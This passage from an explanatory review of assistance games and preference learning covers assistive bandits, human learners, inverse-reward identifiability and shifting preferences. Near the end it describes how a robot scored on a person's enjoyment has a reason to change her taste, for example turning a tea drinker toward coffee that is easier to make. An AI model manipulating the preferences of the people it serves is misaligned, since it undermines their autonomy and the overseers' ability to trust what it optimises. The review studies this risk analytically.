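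This works only while she is still exploring. Choosing tea 99% of the time implies a gap of 4.7σ and choosing it 99.9% of the time implies 6.2σ, but the robot would need to see thousands of cups to tell these apart. The method also requires her choice probabilities at each moment, when the robot sees only one choice. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues had the learner keep the same probabilities for 500 to 2,000 rounds at a time so that the observer could estimate them by counting choices, but a person trying drinks wouldn't keep hers fixed for that long.

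An alternative is to infer beliefs and preferences together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model people who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation when it is close. In one example, a person takes a long route past a noodle shop, which is closed, and eats at a vegetarian café. Perhaps she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed, or was avoiding the doughnut shop on the short route. The method gives each explanation a probability.

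In another example, someone eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. The method gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, on the grounds that the doughnut shop tempted her when she passed it. Of the 50 people who judged the same case, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so there was no clear consensus. Under a model without temptation, however, the count would have implied that she preferred doughnuts.

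The people in these examples are ignorant about shops but know how much they would enjoy the noodles, so the known-reward assumption still holds. One could extend the method by replacing the belief that a shop is closed with the belief that coffee is horrible, but the extension would have a limit that Evans and colleagues point out. If a person doesn't think the noodle shop is open, she behaves the same way however much she likes noodles. Similarly, watching a woman drink tea for years may show the robot that she expects to dislike coffee, but the robot can't learn whether she would dislike it until she tries some.

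## Helping someone who is still learning her reward

A robot that makes the drinks can get her to try coffee. Chan and colleagues model this situation as the assistive multi-armed bandit. Her average reward from each arm never changes, but neither she nor the robot knows it at the start, so the model keeps the fixed-reward assumption and gives up the known-reward assumption. Each round goes as follows:

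1. She asks for an arm, going by the arms she has had so far and the rewards they gave her.
2. The robot sees her request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. She sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot doesn't see the reward.

The human and the robot both want to keep regret low, and regret depends only on the arms the robot actually pulls. The robot chooses every arm, but it can learn what she likes only from her requests.

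### Giving up a good drink after a bad cup

Suppose tea is worth 0.5 to her every morning, and she knows it. A cup of coffee is worth 1 if it's good and 0 if it's bad. Seven cups in ten are good, so coffee is worth 0.7 on average, but she doesn't know that. She is a greedy learner, who asks for whichever drink has the higher average so far. She asks for coffee when the averages are equal, so she starts with coffee.

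Her average for coffee drops below 0.5 as soon as she has had more bad cups than good ones. Let $x$ be the probability that this ever happens. A bad first cup, which has a probability of 0.3, is enough. After a good first cup, the bad cups have to catch up by one and then by one more, and each of these has probability $x$. So

$$x = 0.3 + 0.7x^2$$

This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler plays until her money runs out. The equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/7. The surplus of good cups over bad ones grows by an average of 0.4 per cup, which rules out 1, so the probability is 3/7, or about 43%.

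Once she switches to tea, she learns nothing more about coffee, so she never goes back and loses 0.2 every morning from then on. A robot that gives her whatever she asks for produces the same result as if she were alone.

### Coffee on a schedule

Suppose the robot pours coffee on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever she asks for, and follows her requests on all other days. When she gives up on coffee, she has had one more bad cup than good ones. She needs 2.5 more cups on average to even the count, and then she asks for coffee again. She may give up more than once, but on average she does so only 0.75 times in her life. So on average, it takes fewer than two coffees she didn't ask for before she keeps asking for coffee for good.

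The schedule lowers her reward if coffee is the worse drink. If only three cups in ten were good, each scheduled coffee would lose her 0.2 on average, or about 6 in total for the 31 scheduled in the first 1,000 days. If coffee is the better drink, she loses about 85 on average over the same period without the schedule.

The scheduled coffees must never stop. If the robot poured five and then left her alone, there would be a 16% chance that most of the five were bad. The coffees must also become rarer, because if the robot forced a worse drink on her every tenth day, she would lose an average of 0.02 in reward per day forever. Scheduling them on square-numbered days meets both requirements, since the number of coffees grows without limit while their share of days shrinks towards zero.

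Chan and colleagues prove a more general result. Their robot pulls every arm at scheduled times that become rarer, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has requested most often. This strategy works for anyone who requests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm. Because the robot never stops sampling any arm, her averages approach the true values, and the best arm eventually becomes her most frequent request. The average regret per round then approaches zero, a property called consistency.

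### When the robot thinks she already knows

If she knows her reward and only slips now and then, the robot needs no schedule. It can simply pull the arm she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues show that this robot's total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. If she requests arm $i$ with probability $f_i$ and the best arm with probability $f_*$, the total is at most

$$\sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_*}-\sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

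because the chance that slips outnumber correct requests shrinks exponentially with time. If she prefers coffee by 0.2 and asks for it 90% of the time, the limit is 0.5, the cost of two and a half wrong cups in a lifetime. In an ordinary bandit, where nobody knows the rewards, even the best algorithm's regret keeps growing with the logarithm of time. A weaker result needs only that she requests the best arm most often, and guarantees consistency.

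The same robot can fail forever when it helps the greedy learner. Suppose her first coffee is bad, so she asks for tea the next day. The robot has now heard one request for each drink, and if it breaks ties by her latest request, it pours tea. She learns nothing new about coffee and asks for tea again. After a thousand days the robot has heard 999 requests for tea and one for coffee, and its model treats them as a thousand independent pieces of evidence, even though all 999 requests for tea are based on the same bad cup of coffee.

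The proof follows the same steps. Once both of them have chosen the drink of known value in the same round, they keep choosing it, and this happens with positive probability when the other drink is better. The theorem doesn't imply that she would be better off without the robot, and in this kitchen she is slightly better off with it, because it sometimes keeps pouring coffee for a while after she has lost interest. The chance of getting stuck is between 30% and 43% with the robot, compared with 43% if she is alone.

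The robot harms a woman who would have corrected her own mistake. Suppose she picks a drink at random one morning in ten. Left alone, she would keep trying coffee and eventually discover that she likes it better. But once she has chosen tea more often than coffee, the robot treats her occasional requests for coffee as slips and pours tea. This stops her from trying coffee, which is the only way she could learn that she prefers it.

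### A poor learner who is easy to help

Someone who follows win-stay, lose-shift keeps switching indefinitely. Suppose coffee is good seven times in ten and tea five times in ten. She drinks coffee for an average of 3.3 mornings in a row and tea for 2, so she has the worse drink on 37.5% of mornings. She therefore averages 0.075 fewer good drinks a morning than if she always drank coffee.

Yet a robot that knows her rule can help her as well as if it observed every reward directly. She asks for the same drink again only after a good cup, so the robot can treat her request as a report on the last cup rather than as an instruction. It tallies the good and bad cups for each drink and uses an optimal bandit algorithm to choose the next drink. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 and 1.

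Her rule wouldn't even need to be sensible. If she asked for tea after every bad cup and coffee after every good one, whichever drink she'd just had, the robot could do just as well. But she would have to keep following her rule while the robot overrides her. A person who asks for tea after a bad coffee and gets another coffee may start asking differently, or stop asking.

To put a limit on what any robot can do, Chan and colleagues use mutual information, which measures in bits how much her requests $h_1,\dots,h_t$ reveal about which arm $j^*$ is best. If the robot picks a wrong arm in round $t$ with probability at most $f(t)$, and there are $N$ arms, then

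$$I(j^*;\, h_1,\dots,h_t) \ge (1-f(t))\log_2 N - 1$$

With four drinks, a robot that is wrong at most 10% of the time needs at least 0.8 bits of information about which one is best. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that guessing accurately from a message requires the message to carry enough information. The bound is loose, and with two drinks it is zero or negative, so it rules nothing out. A useful corollary is that her requests can't reveal more about the best drink than she has learned from the drinks she has tried, so the robot also has to make sure that she tries drinks.

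### Fifty rounds with simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in games of 50 rounds, using the five simulated learners and four arms from their inverse-bandit experiment. For each type of learner, they trained a neural network with a memory to play the robot. The network's inputs were the learner's requests and the robot's own past choices. The simulator's rewards guided the training, but the finished robot had no access to them.

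Someone who knew the best arm from the start would earn 40 on average. Over 100,000 games, the best learner without help, using a near-optimal plan called the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. The win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of about 7.3 alone and 3.5 with her robot. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training. The robots also helped the three other imperfect learners.

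They then paired every learner with every robot. The table gives the change in her total reward compared with playing alone. Each column is a robot trained for one kind of human. The "noisy optimist" is a learner who favours arms that might turn out to be good.

| How she chooses | Robot for a mostly greedy learner | For win-stay, lose-shift | For Thompson sampling | For a noisy optimist | For the Gittins index | For someone who knows her reward |
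|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Noisy optimist | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows her reward, with slips | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

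The last column matters most for the critique of value learning. A robot built for someone who knows her reward left four of the five learners worse off than having no robot. The mostly greedy learner lost almost a tenth of what she could have earned with perfect knowledge. Regret for the win-stay, lose-shift learner was about 9.2, more than two and a half times her regret with the right robot.

Merely knowing that she is learning isn't enough either. There are sixteen ways to pair one of the four imperfect learners with a robot trained for the wrong kind of learner, and she gained in only nine of them. The mostly greedy learner gained only from the robot trained for her. That same robot helped all four, however, so a designer who didn't know which kind of learner she was would do best to start there. The robot for the Gittins index hurt everyone except the noisy optimist. (The paper's text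 says that it hurt performance across the board.)

Chan and colleagues also compared regret with how much the first five requests revealed about the best arm. Across a dozen or so strategies, the correlation was −0.82, so learners who revealed more tended to have less regret once they had help. Some of these strategies are variants with more or less randomness, and within each family, learners using the less random variants were easier to help. A person who always asks for what has gone best so far gives the robot more information than one who often picks at random, even if the second person would have done well on her own.

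### Explore, observe, exploit

In the basic game, the robot hears her request every round and then chooses which arm to pull. Chan and colleagues also tested a version in which the robot moves first and either pulls an arm or lets her pull one, so it can learn from her only by giving up control. The trained robots first pulled different arms so that she could find out what each was like, then let her choose, and spent the remaining rounds pulling the arm she chose. A robot trained for someone who already knows her reward skipped the first stage. Win-stay, lose-shift is less appealing in this version, because the robot can't learn how she liked the last pull without letting her choose the next one.

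The pattern has a simple logic in an earlier game about tea and coffee. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, an undergraduate thesis (Chan, 2017), changes what each player observes in the assistance game. The reward parameter θ is still fixed, but neither player observes it. Only the person sees the reward in each round. The original assistance game is the special case in which her first reward reveals the value of θ.

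In the thesis's example, a robot helps a person who likes either tea or coffee. Her favourite gives her a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and making the drink herself reduces her reward by 0.1. If she knows which she likes, the robot should let her make the first drink and then make the same one every day after that. Her total reward over 15 days is then 14.9. If she doesn't know, she picks her first drink at random and the same robot keeps repeating that choice, so her total averages 7.4. Without a robot it would average 13.0, because she learns which drink she likes from one cup. The best robot makes her a drink on the first day so that she finds out, lets her make her own on the second, and makes that drink from then on, for an average total of 14.4.

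Chan trained robots for two other women in the same kitchen. One expects to dislike both drinks, so she sticks with the first one she tries. Her robot learned to make her one of each before letting her choose. The other woman learns quickly but picks at random on one day in five, and her robot watched her choose at least twice before taking over.

The wider game can include a changing world as well as a set of arms, but it is much harder to solve because the robot must also track what she has come to believe. If she and the robot each choose between two drinks every day, there are $4^{15}$, or about a billion, possible histories after 15 days, even without counting how she felt about each drink. Chan made the problem manageable by fixing her strategy and giving it to the robot. Even then, with four arms, one standard planner helped only the win-stay, lose-shift learner, so most of the thesis's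 experiments used trained networks. The later paper also used them, because such planners take too long on each move to play many games.

### How much such a simple model can show

In 2026 Chan judged that the paper's setting may have been too simple to be interesting. The human's actions don't change her surroundings, and computer strategies take the place of real people. Training a network against a simulated human also doesn't address how to build the idea into a practical system. Chan thought that a small application to real human data would have been more valuable than most of the theorems, and that hardly anybody in AI safety had built on the work. Assistance games had proved too hard to apply to large models, and developers had turned to cruder ways of training on human preferences.

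Simplicity counts against some of the results more than others. The greedy learner and her bad cup of coffee are a counterexample to the assumption that she knows her reward, and simplicity makes a counterexample stronger. If the assumption can fail for ever with two drinks and a fixed taste, a designer has no reason to trust it in a richer world. Chan regards this as the paper's main contribution, which seems right. In the tea-and-coffee game, the same mistake can lose her nearly half of what she would have earned alone.

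The encouraging results deserve less weight. The win-stay, lose-shift theorem requires the robot to know her rule exactly, and the table shows that the benefit quickly disappears when the robot has the wrong rule. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) notes that simple bandit algorithms capture some of the psychology of how people play such games, but that describing people seems to require a richer model. So a robot trained for any of the five learners would probably have the wrong model of a real person.

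### Helping without knowing her exact method

Researchers on recommender systems have studied the same problem under weaker assumptions. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who accepts or rejects each option the system offers. She keeps a range of plausible values for every option, and the range narrows as she gains experience. She rejects an option only if its entire range lies below another option's. The system sees whether she accepts an option, but never how much she enjoyed it.

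The system keeps offering things until she has accepted enough of them, and only then treats a refusal as final. Early refusals are unreliable because they may rest on a few unlucky experiences. In one standard version of her rule, with two drinks, the system must wait for 40 accepted cups to be 90% sure of finding the better one, and for 4,000 to be 99.9% sure. Yao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth, in which cutting the chance of error to a hundredth takes about a hundred times as many offers. If the system could see her rewards, which she may want to keep private or be reluctant to rate on forms, the same improvement would take only about three times as many.

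In a second model, from *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the system offers two items at a time and observes which one she picks. She can be optimistic, pessimistic or erratic about unfamiliar items, as long as her estimates improve at some minimum rate. The method's regret over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{1/2+\gamma}$, where γ runs from 0 for a fast learner towards ½ for someone who hardly learns. To halve its average loss, the system needs about four times as many rounds when γ is close to 0 and sixteen times as many when γ is ¼. When γ is ½, it can't reduce the average loss.

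Both models allow a broad class of strategies instead of one exact strategy, which makes them more plausible foundations than a robot trained for one learner. They still assume that she is learning a fixed reward and that her errors fade with experience. Yao and colleagues also describe a case like the bad cup of coffee, in which she underrates the best item, declines it, and so gets no experience that could correct her.

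*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the original game to someone whose errors don't fade. The simulated human dislikes losses more than she likes equal gains, and overrates small probabilities. The robot sees what kind of outcome she got, such as "small win", but not what it is worth to her. It looks for values that would explain her past requests given the bias, then uses those values without the bias to pick the arm with the highest average value.

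The results were modest, even though the robot knew the strength of every bias. They averaged 300 games of 300 rounds each:

| | Unbiased learner | Biased learner alone | Biased learner with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riskier arm is better | 100.4 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| The safer arm is better | 155.9 | 161.4 | 159.2 |

When the riskier arm was better, the robot closed about an eighth of the gap to the unbiased learner, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant. When the safer arm was better, the robot made her results worse by about the same amount, and that loss was significant. The experiment also counts caution as a mistake by definition. A woman who chooses a reliable cup of tea over a gamble on a better coffee may simply want reliability, in which case a robot that "corrects" her would get her preferences wrong.

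### Experiments with people

The experiment closest to the assistive bandit came from an overlapping group of researchers and appeared shortly before it. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. Each player named a machine, saw which one a program would pick, and then made the final choice.

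People playing alone had an average regret of 23, as did one of the programs. A second program, which explored less as the end approached, had a regret of 22. The gap between the two programs grew from one point to six when people played with them. People and the second program did better together than either did alone. A mostly greedy program with a regret of 36 was about as good a partner as the program with a regret of 23. Pandya and colleagues thus found a pattern in people similar to what the theory says about the human side, that skill at learning alone is a poor guide to how well the pair will do.

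The players immediately switched to the suggested machine on only about 4% of pulls, or once a game, but the suggestions affected what they chose later. When they played alone, they took 5.4 pulls on average to choose a machine that the second program would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they saw its suggestions. A robot that expects people either to follow a suggestion immediately or to ignore it would miss most of its influence on them.

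This game leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the program could observe every reward. The rewards were also points, and the players already knew that more points were better, so they were learning which machine gave more points, not what they liked. Similarly, participants in the robot-arm study by Tian and colleagues learned how the arm moved rather than what they wanted from it.

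Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, studied people who were still finding out what they liked. Twenty-five participants designed signals for a small household robot, and could try out any of thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. A robot that assumed they knew their reward would treat everything they tried as a favourite. Dennler and colleagues inferred only that the options people try differ from the ones they skip in ways they care about. If someone tests three kinds of bark and skips all the chimes, she may not want a barking robot, but she is evidently thinking about how doglike it should sound.

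They used this to learn which features of a signal matter, and tested those features with 42 other people. The features captured preferences better, and with fewer questions, than features learned from the signals alone. So exploratory choices can be useful evidence even when nobody knows the rule behind them. However, the robot only used people's exploration to ask the next person better questions, and didn't help anyone explore.

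Conversational AI assistants can also help people learn by explaining. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, such as its price, neckline and material. Participants could answer straight away or first ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

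A stated preference is weaker evidence of what a person likes than her reaction to a cup of coffee she has drunk. In the sweater study, nobody wore the sweater, and the researchers counted any written answer as a preference. Someone who has just seen three necklines may pick one because she has to write something. People asked to price an unpleasant noise did the same when the experimenters supplied a number.

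Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test with simulated customers. Each customer has a fixed target item but at first is aware of only some of the features that make it right for her. She becomes aware of others when the assistant asks, shows or explains in the right way. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommends five items and she picks one, judging only by the features she has learned to care about. None of the five leading language models they tested got customers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any category. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 94.3% when it received the full list of preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to help the customer form them. Some models asked many questions, a strategy suited to customers who already know all the answers.

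## Telling the kinds of change apart from behaviour

How a robot should help someone depends on why her choices have changed. Suppose that a woman has poured tea for months, apart from a slip one morning in ten, and then pours coffee three mornings running. There are at least five explanations:

- **Noise:** she still prefers tea and has slipped three times.
- **Drift:** her taste has changed, and she now prefers coffee.
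- **A new subgoal:** she prefers tea but has a deadline on Friday, and coffee keeps her awake.
- **Adaptation:** the robot recently started setting out the coffee things, and she goes along with it.
- **Learning:** she tried coffee at a friend's house and now thinks she may like it better.

If her taste has changed, the robot should switch to coffee for good. If she has a deadline, it should go back to tea on Saturday, and if she is only going along with the robot, it should put the coffee things away.

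### Three coffees

Noise is easy to reject. Three slips in a row have a probability of $0.1^3 = 0.001$. If her taste has a 5% chance of changing overnight, the probability that it changes and she then makes three matching choices is

$$0.05 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.036,$$

which is 36 times as high. Each further coffee multiplies that ratio by nine. The result does depend on how often tastes change. If hers changed less than once in 729 mornings, or about two years, three slips would be the better explanation, and the robot would have to wait for a fourth coffee.

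The other three explanations are much harder to separate from drift. If each has the same 5% chance of having begun the night before the first coffee, and she then pours coffee nine mornings in ten, each also has a likelihood of 0.036. After three coffees, noise has a probability of about 0.5%, and drift, a subgoal, adaptation and learning have just under 25% each. If she keeps pouring coffee for ten mornings and the deadline hasn't passed, those four still have 25% each, because every cup has the same probability under all four models.

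Different starting probabilities would make one explanation more likely than the other, but only by assumption. If she has a 30% chance of going along with the robot, adaptation is six times as likely as drift both before and after the three coffees.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. Two possible worlds can produce the same record of behaviour but require different actions. If a method that uses only the record picks the first action with probability $q$, it picks the second with probability at most $1-q$. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the record. Reliable statements from the person, interventions, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds can overcome this limit.

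### Events that would separate them

The four explanations do make different predictions about what she will do when something else changes:

| Explanation | Her deadline passes | The robot goes back to setting out tea | She has several bad cups of coffee | Someone asks her why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Tea nine times in ten, as always | The same | The same | "No particular reason" |
| Drift | Stays with coffee | Stays with coffee | Stays with coffee, because she knows she usually likes it | "I've gone off tea" |
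| New subgoal | Returns to tea | Coffee until the deadline | Coffee, if it still keeps her awake | "I need to stay awake" |
| Adaptation | Stays with coffee | Probably returns to tea | Coffee, while the robot sets it out | "It was already out", or a reason she has made up |
| Learning | Stays with coffee | Stays with coffee | May return to tea | "I think I like it", which may be wrong |

The robot can tell a subgoal from the other kinds of change by her response to the deadline, adaptation by her response to the coffee things being put away, and learning by her response to bad coffee. No event in the table would make her behave differently only if her taste had drifted, so the robot can identify drift only by ruling out the other three.

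Suppose she pours tea on the first two mornings after the deadline. This has probability 0.81 if coffee was a subgoal and about 0.05 if her taste had drifted, allowing for the chance that it drifts back. The odds that coffee was a subgoal are then about 16 to 1. A third morning of tea raises them only to about 19 to 1, because a single change of taste would explain all three teas. The robot would learn more by watching what she does around the next deadline.

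Her return to tea after the robot goes back to it would be strong evidence of adaptation, but her staying with coffee would be only weak evidence against it. If she follows the robot's lead with a probability of 0.3 each morning, there is a 34% chance that she will still be pouring coffee three mornings after the robot switches. The explanations can also be true together. She may have discovered that she likes coffee because the robot set it out, in which case she won't go back to tea, and the robot may wrongly conclude that it had no influence on her.

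Someone's reaction to bad coffee helps show whether she is learning what she likes only while she is still making up her mind. Suppose she compares the average value of the coffee she has drunk so far with tea, which is worth 0.5 to her, and each cup of coffee is worth either 1 or 0. After three good cups, it takes four bad ones to send her back to tea. After thirty good cups, it takes thirty-one, and by then she behaves almost exactly like someone who has always known that she likes coffee.

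### Asking her why

Asking a person why they made a choice can be faster than waiting to observe more of their behaviour. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) show how a stated reason can distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices equally well. In their example, a person always chooses a large red box over a small blue one. If a reward model assigns one weight to size and another to redness, only their sum affects how well the model fits these choices. A weight of 2 on size and 0 on redness fits as well as 0 on size and 2 on redness, but the two lead to opposite choices between a large blue box and a small red one.

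Their method asks for a reason, such as "because it is large", and turns it into a direction ψ in the space of features that the model uses. It then splits the features φ of each option into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Training makes the first part account for the person's choice and limits how much the remainder can contribute. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours in simulated robot tasks, the method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as methods without it. Robots trained with it succeeded up to twice as often on new tasks. But the method treats the stated reason as correct, and these tests don't show what happens when a person is mistaken about her reasons.

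*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how far to trust such reasons. In its main experiments, Americans made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The correlation between what they said and the weights that best fitted their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, and more accurate than other people who had seen all of the same choices. Participants were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used to combine the nine attributes.

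However, Morris and colleagues checked people's reports against a model fitted to their choices, so the study can't show that people know anything their choices don't reveal. It shows that a few questions can replace many observations. It also covers only what people weighed when choosing a home, since nobody had to live in the homes. Someone can accurately report that she chose a house for its kitchen and later find that she hardly cooks.

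Asking the coffee drinker fails for the same reason if she is still learning. Suppose, for illustration, that she would say "I've gone off tea" 80% of the time if her taste had drifted, 50% if she were a learner who had enjoyed three cups, 30% if she were following the robot without noticing (adaptation), and 5% if she had a deadline (a subgoal). If the four explanations start out equally likely, her answer puts drift at 48%, learning at 30%, adaptation at 18% and a subgoal at 3%. It almost rules out the deadline but hardly separates drift from learning. A learner reports what she believes about her taste, and after three cups she may be wrong, so asking again won't help until she has drunk more coffee.

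### Any behaviour fits any reward

All these tests assume something about how she gets from what she wants to what she does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour can't supply that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The result is her policy π, which covers what she does in every situation:

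$$p(R) = \pi$$

The robot sees the policy π and has to work out the reward function $R$. But for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is.

Interventions don't avoid this result. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot knows her whole policy from the start, so it already knows what she will do when the deadline passes or the robot puts the coffee away. Several absurd explanations fit perfectly, whatever she does. She may have no preferences at all and pour drinks out of habit. She may want only to do exactly what she does. Or her reward function may be the reverse of what we think, and she may always choose what she likes least.

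The possible losses are large. Suppose one drink is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and the robot can't tell which is which. If it always makes tea, it may lose her 2 a cup, and if it tosses a coin, it loses her 1 a cup on average, whichever drink she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the robot does, there is a reward function consistent with her behaviour under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

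Their poker example is less absurd. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that he probably doesn't have those cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. In practice, we could tell the two apart by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that interpreting what we saw would already require many assumptions about people.

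### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of her behaviour doesn't single out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The explanation that she has no preferences and just follows this policy adds only a few lines to the policy's program, so it is among the simplest available. A sensible explanation also has to record which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and how large they are, which they argue makes it longer. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

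The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. If people do pursue their wants somewhat imperfectly, a description of those wants and faults might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, even if that description is complicated. The explanation without preferences would then be slightly longer. A similar argument would also seem to count against inferring the laws of physics, since "these events happen" could always be offered as a law, and few scientists would accept that conclusion.

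The upside-down reward is harder to dismiss, because turning the sensible explanation upside down adds only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. Even that small difference in length depends on the programming language. Many engineers write programs that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and in a language designed for that, the upside-down version could be shorter.

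### Assumptions that can fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly infer what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they define what counts as a mistake. Allais and Savage disagreed about whether the same pairs of answers contained an error, and more answers would not have settled the disagreement.

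Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids, some of them shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network had to learn how each kind of person planned and what that person wanted. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then added one of two further assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that her reward is known in some of the tasks. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a robot could earn using what the network inferred.

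| What the method assumes about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| She always chooses the best action | 67.0% |
| She is Boltzmann rational | 79.7% |
| She is close to optimal, and the network learns the rest | 86.4% |
| Her reward is known in some tasks, and the network learns the rest | 89.5% |
| Only that she plans the same way each time | 2.6% |

As the theorem would lead us to expect, the network in the last row learned almost nothing useful from 8,000 demonstrations without the assumption that people tend to pursue what they want. The assumptions needn't be exact to help, but flexibility reduced performance. When the simulated person was optimal, the network that saw some known rewards earned 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planner with the right assumption.

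Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that slight errors in the assumed model of a person can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model. A bias can even help a robot infer the reward if the robot knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person near a dangerous hole walks away whichever reward she prefers, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she values more.

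*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to limit the damage from a wrong model. It objects that the Boltzmann formula treats every departure from a person's reward as random noise, and proposes adjusting β, the parameter for how reliably she chooses, so that answers likely to be biased count for less. In the kitchen, lowering β from 2.2 to 0.5 would weaken the evidence from three coffees from 729 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. That would prevent the robot from becoming overconfident, but it wouldn't reveal whether she had a deadline or was following the robot. Giving every answer less weight doesn't correct a bias that pushes them all in the same direction.

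*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead starts with tasks where the researchers know the reward or can label it, and trains a system to infer reward directly from behaviour. Economists use known goals similarly. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why some such information is necessary even if people choose by the Boltzmann formula. If a woman chooses between two drinks in two situations, her behaviour provides only two numbers, the probability that she picks coffee in each situation. By their formula, her rewards, beliefs and patience contain eleven unknowns.

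Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that avoids much of this problem. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could infer the player's beliefs about the chances of winning from the direction of each serve. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments reveals her rewards up to a constant. That supports changing the woman's circumstances to see what she does, but the proof requires a known rule for how she chooses, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave that rule open.

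A robot could use the same approach by first watching her play a game she wants to win, to learn how often she makes mistakes and how readily she follows suggestions. It would then have to assume that she behaves the same way at breakfast. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The assumption seems especially doubtful for how she learns, because how quickly she works out which move wins is a poor guide to how many cups she needs before she knows whether she likes coffee.

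## Robots that can change the reward they serve

A robot that sets out coffee every morning may turn a tea drinker into a coffee drinker. If coffee is less work to make and the robot is scored on how much she enjoys her drink, it has a reason to change her taste. Most of the models so far exclude this influence, because they keep her reward fixed or assume that its changes are set in advance. The online assistance game loses its guarantees once preferences can respond to earlier rounds. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) include the robot's effect on her reward in the model and ask which version of her the robot should serve.

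### A reward that the robot's actions can move

Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), combines the states and actions of an ordinary Markov decision process with a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters. Two parts are new:

- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next state and the next θ.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, a separate reward function for each θ.

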